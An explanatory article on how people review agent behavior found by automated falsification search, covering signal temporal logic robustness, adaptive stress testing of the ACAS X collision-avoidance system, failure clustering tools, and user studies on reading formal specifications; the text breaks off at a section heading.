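# Human review of agent behavior found by automated search: what reviewers catch and miss

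## What reviewers are shown and what counts as a catch

Engineers often test an agent by automated search. An agent is any system that acts step by step toward a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a driving program, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. The engineers write down what the agent must do or avoid. A search program then runs the agent many times, usually in simulation, and varies the conditions until a run breaks a rule. Runs that break no rules can also contain behavior nobody wanted. A person usually has to review recordings of both kinds of run and decide which show a real problem. Finding a bad run does no good if the reviewer approves it. Few experiments have measured how well people review the results of such searches, so much of the evidence comes from related work, such as checking code or reading transcripts of language-model agents.

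### A rule and its score

The owner of a warehouse robot that fetches goods might want it to reach a shelf within 60 seconds and always stay at least half a meter from people. A *specification* states such demands formally, so that a computer can check them. It can be a set of automatic tests or a formula. For machines that move, engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Dejan Nickovic and Oded Maler introduced STL in 2004, according to lecture slides from the University of Trieste.

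Write $s(t)$ for the robot's distance to the shelf at second $t$, and $p(t)$ for its distance to the nearest person, both in meters. Count the robot as having arrived once it is within 0.3 meters of the shelf. The owner's two demands become

$$\varphi = F_{[0,60]}(s \le 0.3) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,60]}(p \ge 0.5)$$

$F$ ("eventually") means that the condition in parentheses holds at some moment between second 0 and second 60. $G$ ("globally", or always) means that the condition holds at every moment in that window. The sign $\wedge$ means "and". STL also has "not" and "until", and $G$ is shorthand, since "always safe" means the same as "not eventually unsafe".

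A *trace* is the step-by-step record of one run. The robot's trace holds positions, speeds and motor commands, while a language-model agent's holds messages and tool calls (the commands the model uses to act on other software). The two traces below show only the two distances in the formula. Both robots approach the shelf the same way, but in run B a person comes closer.

| Time (s) | Distance to shelf, both runs (m) | Distance to nearest person, run A (m) | Distance to nearest person, run B (m) |
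|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

A checker could simply answer yes or no for each trace. Search works better with a number, and the usual one is *robustness*, which the Stanford AI Lab explains as a measure of how close a trajectory is to violating the specification. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules. A simple condition scores its own margin, so $p \ge 0.5$ scores $p - 0.5$. "Eventually" takes the largest score in the window, because one good moment is enough. "Always" takes the smallest, because one bad moment is enough to fail. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts. For the robot this gives

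$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_t\,(0.3 - s(t)),\;\; \min_t\,(p(t) - 0.5)\Big)$$

In run A, the best shelf margin is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the worst person margin is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the robustness is 0.2. In run B, the worst person margin is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is also the robustness of the whole run. A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and breaks the formula if its robustness is negative.

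The score leaves out a lot of information. Run A's 0.2 depends only on where the robot parked, not on anything about the person it passed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore also compute a "critical time", the moment that determines the score. For run B it is second 30, which is also where a reviewer would want to look.

### The search for a broken rule

*Falsification* is automated search for a run that breaks a specification. A trace that breaks it, such as run B, is a *counterexample*. The search program proposes starting conditions and inputs, a simulator produces the resulting trace, and a monitor computes its robustness. If the robustness is above zero, the program uses it to choose the next attempt. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods of this kind. One of these methods, described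 in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterward, the car peaks at 119.6 within the window, a robustness of about 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a robustness of about −0.21. Only the second run is a counterexample, but the car in the first run also passes 120 just after the window closes. Whether that is acceptable depends on why somebody chose 20 seconds, which the formula doesn't record.

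Counterexamples have become quick to find, but judging them has not sped up in the same way. A method from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, in which a language model proposes the inputs, ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 standard benchmark specifications against the best tools from the field's 2025 competition. On six of them, its first simulation violated the specification in every run.

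The same machinery can produce runs that satisfy the rule. Putting "not" in front of a formula flips the sign of its robustness, so a search for violations of "not $\varphi$" is a search for traces that satisfy $\varphi$. A trace shown as an example of what a specification permits is a *witness*. (Usage varies: Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues apply the word to the counterexample.)

### A run that satisfies the formula and blocks the fire exit

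Now suppose a loaded pallet stands in the robot's path. In run C the robot pushes the pallet along the aisle until it blocks a fire exit, then continues to the shelf. At every second, the robot's distances to the shelf and to the nearest person match those in run A, so the robustness is again 0.2 and run C is a valid witness. It is also an *intent violation*, behavior that whoever wrote the specification would reject whether or not the specification forbids it.

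No program can tell run C from run A by the formula alone, because the formula uses only two distances and they are the same in both runs. Adding the pallet's position to the trace would not help by itself, since the formula doesn't rank one resting place for a pallet below another. A program could catch run C if it had something more, such as a second rule about exits. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to read traces and flag behavior, could also catch it, since it may well have learned from its training text that fire exits should stay clear. Its label would then be a guess about what the owner wants, and somebody would have to check it.

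*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes the general problem in terms of sets, where even a good formalization of a user's request may allow more programs than the user had in mind. Comparing the formula with the written request cannot reveal the extra programs, because whatever separates intent from formula is probably missing from the request too. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) reaches the same conclusion from software engineering, arguing that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, since the intent exists "only in the user's head".

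Lahiri's example is a specification for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check exposed the gap by using sample inputs together with their correct outputs. This doesn't contradict the claim about programs, because the samples supplied information about the intended behavior that was missing from the formula.

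*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test. A formula can serve as an oracle for the cases it covers. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person, the *human oracle*, who may know informal expectations, norms and facts about the domain that nobody wrote down, such as that fire exits must stay clear.

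Barr and colleagues also discuss the effort required of a human oracle. Testers can reduce it by reviewing fewer and shorter cases, or by making each case easier to understand. Making cases easier to understand matters a good deal for search output, because machine-generated inputs tend to look unlike normal use, and a tester needs time to work out what situation the data represent before judging the response. In work they survey, Afshan and colleagues steered a test generator toward strings that resembled natural language, and people judged the resulting tests faster and more accurately.

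A human oracle can still be wrong. Barr and colleagues allow that one could, on purely philosophical grounds, treat human judgment as correct by definition, but then no reviewer could miss anything. Measuring reviewers requires a standard other than their own judgment. For intent violations, that standard is what the specification's author would say if they saw the behavior clearly. The reviewer may be someone else, or the same author reviewing while tired.

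### Three questions about one trace

A reviewer reading a trace has to judge whether the run could really happen, whether the behavior is unwanted, and whether the fault lies in the agent, the specification or the simulator. A single "good" or "bad" rating mixes these judgments together.

Checking whether a reported run could happen is partly bookkeeping. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition whose falsification category compares search tools, began independently re-running submitted counterexamples in 2021. According to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021), one tool, FalCAuN, reported violations in 49 of 50 trials for one requirement on the simulated car, and the re-run confirmed none of them. FalCAuN searches a simplified model that it learns from the original, and its traces narrowly failed to violate the requirement on the original. Another tool's two counterexamples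 to a different requirement failed because somebody had copied the formula incorrectly. Re-running is now a routine part of the competition, according to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). It spares reviewers from studying traces that do not reproduce. Ernst and colleagues add that near misses are often of practical interest anyway, because they indicate a thin margin in the design.

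A trace can reproduce perfectly in one simulator even when that simulator caused the failure. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping system on the same 70-meter road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, an average of only 47 percent of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. Searching in several simulators at once raised the figure to 70 percent. Agreement between simulators is decent evidence that a failure is real, though simulators can share the same unrealistic simplification.

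The sign of the robustness does not determine whether the behavior is unwanted. Run C satisfies the formula but is unwanted, because the formula is too lax about pallets. The formula is also too strict about technicians. Run B violates it, but suppose the robot had stopped and a technician had walked up to free a jammed wheel. The distance would still have dropped to 0.3 meters, and no sensible owner would object.

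What needs repair depends on where the fault lies. If the robot in run B cut a corner too closely, its control software needs work, but if the simulated person lunged backward into its path at an absurd speed, the software may be fine and the test needs work. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with driving software in *Dynasto*. They trained a hostile second car to provoke crashes. Rewarding every crash encourages absurd ones, so they wrote rules in signal temporal logic (STL) that discard a crash if the hostile car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. The remaining crashes count as the tested car's fault.

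This automates much of the reviewer's work, but it relies on another specification. The safe distance in *Dynasto* assumes that the tested car needs 0.2 seconds to react, where an earlier method assumed zero. A longer reaction time increases the required distance, so some crashes are blamed on the hostile car instead of the tested car. A reviewer could reasonably dispute the choice of 0.2 seconds. Fault is clearer in run C, because the robot satisfied the formula and the formula left out the exit.

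### Counting catches

Suppose that a reviewer looks at 200 traces, of which 10 contain an intent violation. The counts are invented.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent violation | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Acceptable behavior | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The *catch rate*, which statisticians call recall, is the share of intent violations that reviewers recognize among those they are shown, here 7 of 10, or 70 percent. A *false alarm* is acceptable behavior that a reviewer marks as unwanted. Here reviewers raise 19 false alarms on 190 acceptable traces, a rate of 10 percent. *Prevalence* is the share of traces under review that contain an intent violation, here 10 of 200, or 5 percent.

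Prevalence changes how likely a flag is to be right, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. In the table, 7 of the 26 flags are right, a little over a quarter. If the same 10 violations were spread over 2,000 traces, with the catch rate and false-alarm rate unchanged, the reviewer would still catch 7 but would raise 199 false alarms, so only about 3 flags in 100 would be right. Whoever reads the flags would soon be tempted to stop. Fixed rates are also a generous assumption, since people may search differently when they rarely find anything.

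The catch rate covers only what reaches the reviewer. It excludes violations that the search never produced and those lost in *triage*, the step that decides which traces people review first, or at all. If triage is bad, the overall result can be poor even when the catch rate is high. Calculating the catch rate also requires knowing that there were 10 violations. Outside an experiment nobody knows that, because nothing distinguishes the three missed traces from the 171 that the reviewer rightly passed. Researchers can get around this by planting known violations or by doing a second, much more careful review, though that review may also miss some.

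A catch rate also depends on whether it counts individual failures or kinds of failure. Humeniuk and colleagues had roughly 200 distinct failures for each driving system they tested. They turned each trace into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and an algorithm grouped similar sequences into about 12 failure modes per system, which they then examined by hand.

Counting instances and counting kinds can rank reviewers in opposite orders. Suppose 8 of the 10 violations in the table are pallets in front of fire exits, and the other 2 are robots that drag a power cable loose. A reviewer who flags seven blocked exits and neither cable has caught 70 percent of the instances but half of the kinds. Another who flags one exit and one cable has caught 20 percent of the instances and both kinds. The second reviewer is more useful to an owner who wants to repair the specification,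 because one blocked exit is enough to prompt a new clause, and a program can then find the other seven. Someone who has to remove every bad run from a data set would get more help from the first.

A kind of behavior may be easier to catch than a single instance because a reviewer gets several chances, but how much easier depends largely on whether those chances are independent. If each instance has an independent chance $c$ of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of $n$ instances is $1-(1-c)^n$, which is about 83 percent for $c = 0.3$ and $n = 5$. But a reviewer whose screen does not show the fire exits will miss the fifth blocked exit for the same reason as the first.

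## Near mid-air collisions found by search and sorted into categories

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that monitors nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a new one, ACAS X, to replace the existing system, TCAS. While ACAS X was still a prototype, researchers at NASA and elsewhere searched for simulated encounters in which it failed, sorted the failures into categories and reported them to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the search.

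The search targeted *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same moment. A program can check this definition without help, but it can't determine whether ACAS X is at fault in a given near collision or whether a real pilot would ever fly that way.

### An adversary that prefers likely failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the tested system's surroundings as an opponent. In the two-aircraft simulator, each aircraft has its own ACAS X, a simulated pilot and a simple flight model. The starting positions and speeds come from a statistical model of US air traffic, fitted to radar recordings. The pilots obey every advisory (an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute") after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

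The adversary chooses the seed for the simulator's random number generator, which then draws a maneuver from the traffic model. This influences how the pilots fly when no advisory is active, and their turns and speed during an advisory, when only their vertical motion follows the instruction. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so anyone can replay a failure exactly. The method works without access to the inside of ACAS X, which the researchers had only as compiled software.

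One attempt goes as follows:

1. The adversary picks a seed, and the simulator draws the maneuvers and moves forward one second.
2. The adversary receives a reward for that second, which is higher if the maneuvers were likely.
3. The run stops at a near mid-air collision or after 50 steps, and the adversary receives a final reward.
4. A tree search records which choices led to high totals and uses the record to plan the next attempt.

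Write $x_t$ for the maneuvers at step $t$, $s_t$ for the situation at that step, and $d$ for the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a constant, zero or above. The penalty $-d$ draws the search toward close approaches before it has found any failure. The logarithms make the search prefer likely failures, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If one failing run needs two maneuvers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its likelihood is 0.1. Another that needs maneuvers with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02 has a likelihood of 0.0002 and scores lower. Without this term the adversary could simply have one pilot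 dive into the other aircraft at the last moment, which no collision avoidance system could prevent.

### Near collisions by the dozen

Lee and colleagues ran the search on two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters. They also ran a differential version, which drives two simulators with the same seeds and looks for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't.

| Search | Starting situations | Runs returned | Runs with a near mid-air collision |
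|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 27,000 | 28, from 10 starting situations |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 27,000 | 39, from 22 starting situations |

An adversarial search was used to cause these failures, so the results don't estimate risk in real airspace. Ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time. For the 82 two-aircraft situations where the search found no near collision, nobody knows whether one was possible.

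The researchers grouped the near collisions by hand. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory appeared but before the pilot began to respond, so the pilot, now below, climbed straight toward the other aircraft. In others, a pilot at first flew against the advisory, or suddenly accelerated toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely above or below.

The researchers spent much of the review judging whether the behavior was plausible. The search had ranked failures by likelihood, but the researchers judged the sudden maneuvers to be even rarer than the traffic model implied, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory. They also noted that making ACAS X intervene earlier would help in such cases but would cause more alerts in harmless ones.

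In one group from the three-aircraft search, all three aircraft received the same advisory and climbed at the same rate, so they kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three can receive conflicting messages. The developers recognized the problem, which they and the TCAS team were already working to fix. Under the formal definition, this was the same kind of failure as a reckless last-second climb, but it was caused by faulty coordination between the systems.

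### Splitting encounters with a decision tree

People can review a few dozen encounters by hand, but Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues had 10,000 in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017). The encounters came from stress testing another ACAS X prototype, and 863 of them included near mid-air collisions. The data for each encounter contained 77 quantities recorded every second for 50 seconds, or 3,850 values. They built a tool to sort the encounters into groups and describe each group in words.

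The tool is a kind of decision tree, which splits records with a yes-or-no test, then splits each resulting group with another test, and so on. An ordinary tree might test whether the climb rate at second 20 exceeds some threshold. That works badly when the same event happens at second 19 in one encounter and second 31 in another. A *grammar-based decision tree* instead uses formulas in temporal logic, which can test whether something happens at any point ($F$) or holds throughout ($G$). The grammar is a list of rules for building these formulas, and it allows only sensible comparisons, such as a heading with an angle but never with a speed.

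To choose each question, an evolutionary search breeds formulas by swapping and replacing their parts. It looks for a formula $e$ with a low value of

$$f(e) = w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e$$

$N_e$ is the formula's length, counted as the number of nodes in the tree that shows how the grammar builds it. $I_G$ is the *Gini impurity*, which measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. If a share $q$ of a group are near collisions, the group contributes $2q(1-q)$, which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much extra length is acceptable for a given gain in purity.

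Suppose there are ten encounters, four of them near collisions (the numbers are invented). Let $c$ mean that the aircraft are crossing in altitude at a given second, and $w$ that a pilot has an advisory but has not yet responded. For simplicity, a formula's length is the number of symbols in it, not counting parentheses.

| Question | Encounters answering yes | Encounters answering no | Impurity | Length |
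|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(c)$: at some point, the aircraft cross in altitude | 3 near collisions, 3 safe | 1 near collision, 3 safe | 0.500 + 0.375 = 0.875 | 2 |
| $F(c \wedge w)$: at some point, the aircraft cross in altitude and a pilot has yet to respond | 3 near collisions, 0 safe | 1 near collision, 6 safe | 0 + 0.245 = 0.245 | 4 |

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.05$, the short question scores 0.875 + 0.10 = 0.975 and the longer one scores 0.245 + 0.20 = 0.445, so the tree uses the longer one because its score is lower. With $w_2 = 0.4$, the scores would be 1.675 and 1.845, and the tree would use the short one. The longer question separates dangerous crossings from harmless ones by requiring its two conditions to hold at the same second.

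The tree then splits the seven encounters for which the answer was no. It might isolate the last near collision by testing whether the climb rate ever exceeds 60 feet per second. Splitting stops when a group is pure or the tree reaches a set depth. Each final group, or *leaf*, becomes a category, and its description combines the answers on the path to it. A table of phrases turns the formulas into English by replacing $F$ with "at some point" and each variable with its name, which gives sentences such as "at some point, [advisory is active] and [pilot is responding]".

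The impurity formula adds the impurities of the two groups without weighting them by size, so it can favor a split that is much less informative to an engineer. Splitting off just two near collisions from the full 10,000 encounters would score about 0.16, which is better than the score of about 0.30 for a question that grouped 600 near collisions with 100 safe encounters.

### Six categories for the developers

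One of the resulting trees had 16 leaves, six of them for near collisions. Category 1 held only two encounters. In this category, the aircraft stay vertically separated for most of the encounter, then one suddenly accelerates toward the other. In the example shown, the climb rate jumps five seconds before the near collision, which is how long a pilot takes to respond to a first advisory.

In category 5, the aircraft cross in altitude early and begin to move apart. ACAS X does not issue an advisory because the situation seems to be resolving itself, and then the aircraft turn back toward each other. In category 6, the aircraft cross in altitude while the first pilot to receive an advisory is still waiting to respond, and following the advisories then brings them closer together.

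Categories 1 and 6 closely resemble two of the groups the researchers made by hand. This is mildly reassuring, but the two papers share several authors, who knew what tends to go wrong in such encounters.

Over 20 random divisions of the data into training and test sets, the trees classified an average of 95.9 percent of test encounters correctly, compared with 91.4 percent for always answering "safe". The reported averages imply that the trees recognized about 84 percent of the near collisions and put the rest in leaves for safe encounters. An engineer who read only the near-collision categories would therefore miss about one in six. A program can recover the missed ones here because the definition identifies every near collision, but it could not do this for unwanted behavior that no formula defines.

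The researchers passed their results to the ACAS X team to help it understand the failures, check safety and guide development. They don't report whether engineers who had the categories judged encounters more accurately or faster than engineers without them. They measured how easy the rules were to read by counting symbols, about 5.4 per rule. A category reached after four questions combines four rules, or roughly 22 symbols, and even a short temporal formula can be hard to read.

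Researchers could test the categories by giving some engineers the grouped encounters and others the same encounters in random order, then comparing how many real design problems each set of engineers identified. The three-aircraft coordination flaw would have made a good test case because the developers already knew about it.

### Rules from a cart that leaves its track

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, a later system that learned similar rules for agents trained by trial and error. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on agents including one that pushes a cart left and right along a track to keep a pole balanced on top. They counted a run as faulty if the cart went past the end of the track, but not if the pole merely fell. STARLA creates new runs by joining parts of old ones and making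 small changes. It found an average of 2,367 faulty runs, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of executed runs.

To describe so many runs, STARLA first groups situations in which the agent estimates nearly the same future reward for each possible action. Each group is called an *abstract state*. For the cart, this reduced about 250,000 recorded situations to 1,035 abstract states. STARLA then trains a decision tree to identify faulty runs by the abstract states they contain. One rule marks a run as faulty if it includes states 12 and 23 but not state 5.

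Nobody could judge a run from that rule alone, so the researchers had to collect the cart positions, speeds and pole angles behind each number and look at typical values. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand end and the pole leans sharply to the right. The agent has to push right to catch the pole, and so runs off the track. In state 5, the cart still has room and the pole is fairly upright. Readers of the aircraft trees don't need this step because the formulas already use terms such as "climb rate". Those formulas can also require two conditions to hold at the same second, whereas STARLA's rules record only that a state occurred at some time in the run.

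The cart rules had a median precision of 98.75 percent (the share of flagged runs that were faulty) and a median recall of 98.9 percent. But the faulty runs came from the genetic search and the acceptable ones from random execution, so some of this accuracy could come from differences between the two sources that are unrelated to the fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues left a study of how engineers use the rules to future work.

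### Why the search keeps finding the same failure

Once adaptive stress testing has found a near collision, it can score higher only by finding a more likely one. A small change to a harmless turn early in the flight will often produce another near collision with almost the same score. The tree search also returns to choices that scored well before. Because the reward doesn't favor a different kind of failure, the search tends to stay close to the one it has already found.

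In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. In 5,000 runs, random testing found 5 failures and adaptive stress testing found 4,394. Two identical waypoints in a row caused many of these failures. In some failures that only adaptive stress testing found, the waypoints were close together but not identical, about 486 feet apart in one example. A reviewer who had already seen hundreds of duplicate waypoints could easily dismiss these as more duplicates.

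A change to the reward can reduce the repetition. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. With the standard reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. They then rewarded each failure for its average distance from the paths of failures already found. In 4 of the next 25 failures, the leading car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car followed the first too closely. The pedestrian was still at fault in the other 15. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that diversity should be a goal of the search from the start, and uses an evolutionary method designed for it.

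Near-copies have some use. The decision tree for ACAS X needed hundreds of near collisions to learn which conditions mattered, and slight variations show where a failure begins and ends. A human reviewer needs far fewer examples, so it makes sense to keep the copies for the grouping program and show the reviewer a few from each group.

People still have to decide what the grouping program should count as a duplicate. Humeniuk and colleagues used a hostile car to provoke crashes with a car driven by software. To find duplicates, they compared the two cars' positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each crash. They set the threshold using about 100 scenarios that people had selected as similar or distinct. They then grouped the remaining crashes by their sequences of events, counting how many events had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into another. They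 tuned that method on about 100 scenarios that already had group labels. Most of the patterns they then saw in the videos were unsafe sideways moves or failures to slow down.

### Grouping failures in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools use language models to write the descriptions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a language model's failures by text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and contrasts them with nearby successes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups agents' failures by cause and accepts a description only if it fits every failure in its group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Otherwise, the group stays unresolved. The tool then tries the accepted descriptions on failures it had held back. This is a stricter test than a count of symbols, because a short, vague description would fail it. A reviewer still has to decide whether each kind of failure matters, since the test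 only checks whether a description sorts failures correctly.

When a search reports only a few failures, people still do all the sorting. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), an automated search reported 11 failures in software that controls small drones. The team read the flight logs and concluded that seven were faults in how the software changed modes, one was a fault in the underlying autopilot, and three were false positives. Three team members then discussed each confirmed failure and agreed on a category. Because they worked together, readers can't tell how often they would have disagreed if each had read the logs alone.

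People could disagree about the categories without anyone being wrong. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which uses models that interpret images and text to group robot failures, acknowledges that the same data can support several reasonable sets of categories. It also warns that the models may give plausible but incorrect explanations. If a reviewer relies on such an explanation for a whole group, one error could lead them to dismiss every failure in it.

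## Whether people can tell what a formal specification permits

Reviewers would have fewer traces to look at if the owner of a system could read a specification and see what it allows. The warehouse owner, for example, would notice that a formula about two distances leaves the fire exit unprotected, and would add a clause before any search began. Many researchers have assumed that people can read formulas this way. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched a decade of research and found 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to people, none of which reported testing this on anyone but its own authors.

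Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such a test, and the laboratory ran a second one in 2024.

### Judging rules for capture the flag

In the first experiment, 62 adults looked at grids, each with a blue team, a flag and sometimes stationary red opponents. Blue won by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the opponents. Each grid came with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that restricted where blue could go and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because it allowed a losing plan, or invalid because no plan could obey it. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases and earned more for correct answers.

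The specifications appeared as raw formulas, decision trees, or English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. Each specification had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. In MIT News (2023), Siu called the rule sets "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Participants judged an average of 13.6 of 30 cases correctly, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would average 33 percent. Answering "valid" every time would average about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid.

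Accuracy depended heavily on whether the specification was valid. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but the reverse was true on specifications that allowed blue to lose. A reviewer with this bias tends to approve specifications that need repair. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

Participants more familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored only somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were highly confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Education was a significant factor in the full statistical model, but its correlation with score was not significant when tested separately.

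The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, but all the specifications were short, so this result may not hold for long ones.

### Drawing runs before answering

Making people work through more plans might help if they stop at the first winning plan they think of. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a sequel, tested this with 55 participants. Blue now won by reaching a goal square within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications was valid. The specifications were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols and three to five levels of nesting, and used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY in place of symbols.

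The researchers borrowed *active learning*, a teaching method in which students learn by doing a task themselves, in this case drawing runs on the grid. The machine-learning technique of the same name is unrelated.

| Condition | Required before answering "valid" | Required before answering "invalid" | Accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No active learning | Nothing | Nothing | 62% ± 13% | 20 |
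| Active learning | Three runs that obey the specification and win | One run that obeys the specification and loses | 66% ± 16% | 36 |
| Active learning with feedback | The same, with a program checking each run | The same, with a program checking each run | 67% ± 16% | 40 |

In the feedback condition, the program rejected any run that broke the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, a participant could give up and guess, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without feedback, participants could submit runs that broke the specification without finding out. People in the first condition had no drawing tool, but they had scratch paper, so some may have sketched runs anyway.

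Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. These figures exclude eight people who the researchers judged had given up on the task.

The groups were small, with about 15 people each. A rough 95 percent range, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, puts drawing with feedback between about 6 points worse and 16 points better than no drawing. A modest benefit is therefore possible, though participants who drew runs took about twice as long.

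The second experiment offered two answers instead of three, so the rise from 45 to 65 percent doesn't show that people had improved. Experience, education and the true answer had no significant effect this time. The bias toward "valid" is therefore less certain than the first experiment alone suggests.

### A formula that lets the robot miss the goal

The following item is invented, but it follows the rules of the second experiment. Blue starts in column 0, row 0. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. The goal is in column 8, row 4. A red player stands in column 4, row 4, so blue loses if it enters any square in columns 3 to 5 and rows 3 to 5. Write $x$ for blue's column and $y$ for its row. The specification is

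$$G_{[0,30]}(x \le 2 \vee x \ge 6 \vee y \le 2) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(x = 8) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(y = 4)$$

The sign $\vee$ means "or". The first part keeps blue away from the red player at every step. The other two parts require blue to be in column 8 at some point and in row 4 at some point. In the runs below, blue moves in a straight line between the positions listed.

| Step | Run D (column, row) | Run E (column, row) |
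|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 8 | (8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 12 | (8, 4), the goal | (4, 0) |
| 16 | (8, 4) | (8, 0) |
| 30 | (8, 4) | (8, 0) |

Run D wins. Run E is in row 4 at step 4 and in column 8 from step 16, but never in both at once. It satisfies the formula but loses, so the specification is invalid. The author would repair it by putting both conditions inside one "eventually", which gives $F_{[0,30]}(x = 8 \wedge y = 4)$.

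Run E is easy to overlook because 8 and 4 are the goal's coordinates, so the formula looks like an instruction to go there. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research in which trained computer scientists made similar mistakes, treating a case as relevant to a rule because the wording matched. Readers also tend to picture a robot heading for the goal. Walking up to row 4 and back down would be pointless, but the formula allows it.

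Drawing runs might not expose the problem. A participant could draw run D and two small variations of it, and the program would accept all three. The participant would then answer "valid", having followed the instructions perfectly. That answer is wrong if even one losing run exists, and three winning runs can't rule that out.

The data from Hurley and colleagues fit this explanation. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that obeyed it. Among runs drawn without feedback, 34 percent broke the specification, some by a single time step and others because the participant had ignored whole parts of it. Some participants may therefore have correctly answered "invalid" based on a losing run that the specification ruled out.

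One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get tagged by a red player, then checked whether it could also lose by running out of time. This is falsification by hand, and a search program could do the same for the formula above by looking for a run that satisfies the formula but breaks the rule for winning. The warehouse has no such rule for the fire exits, so the owner would still have to judge the witnesses.

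### Which satisfying examples help

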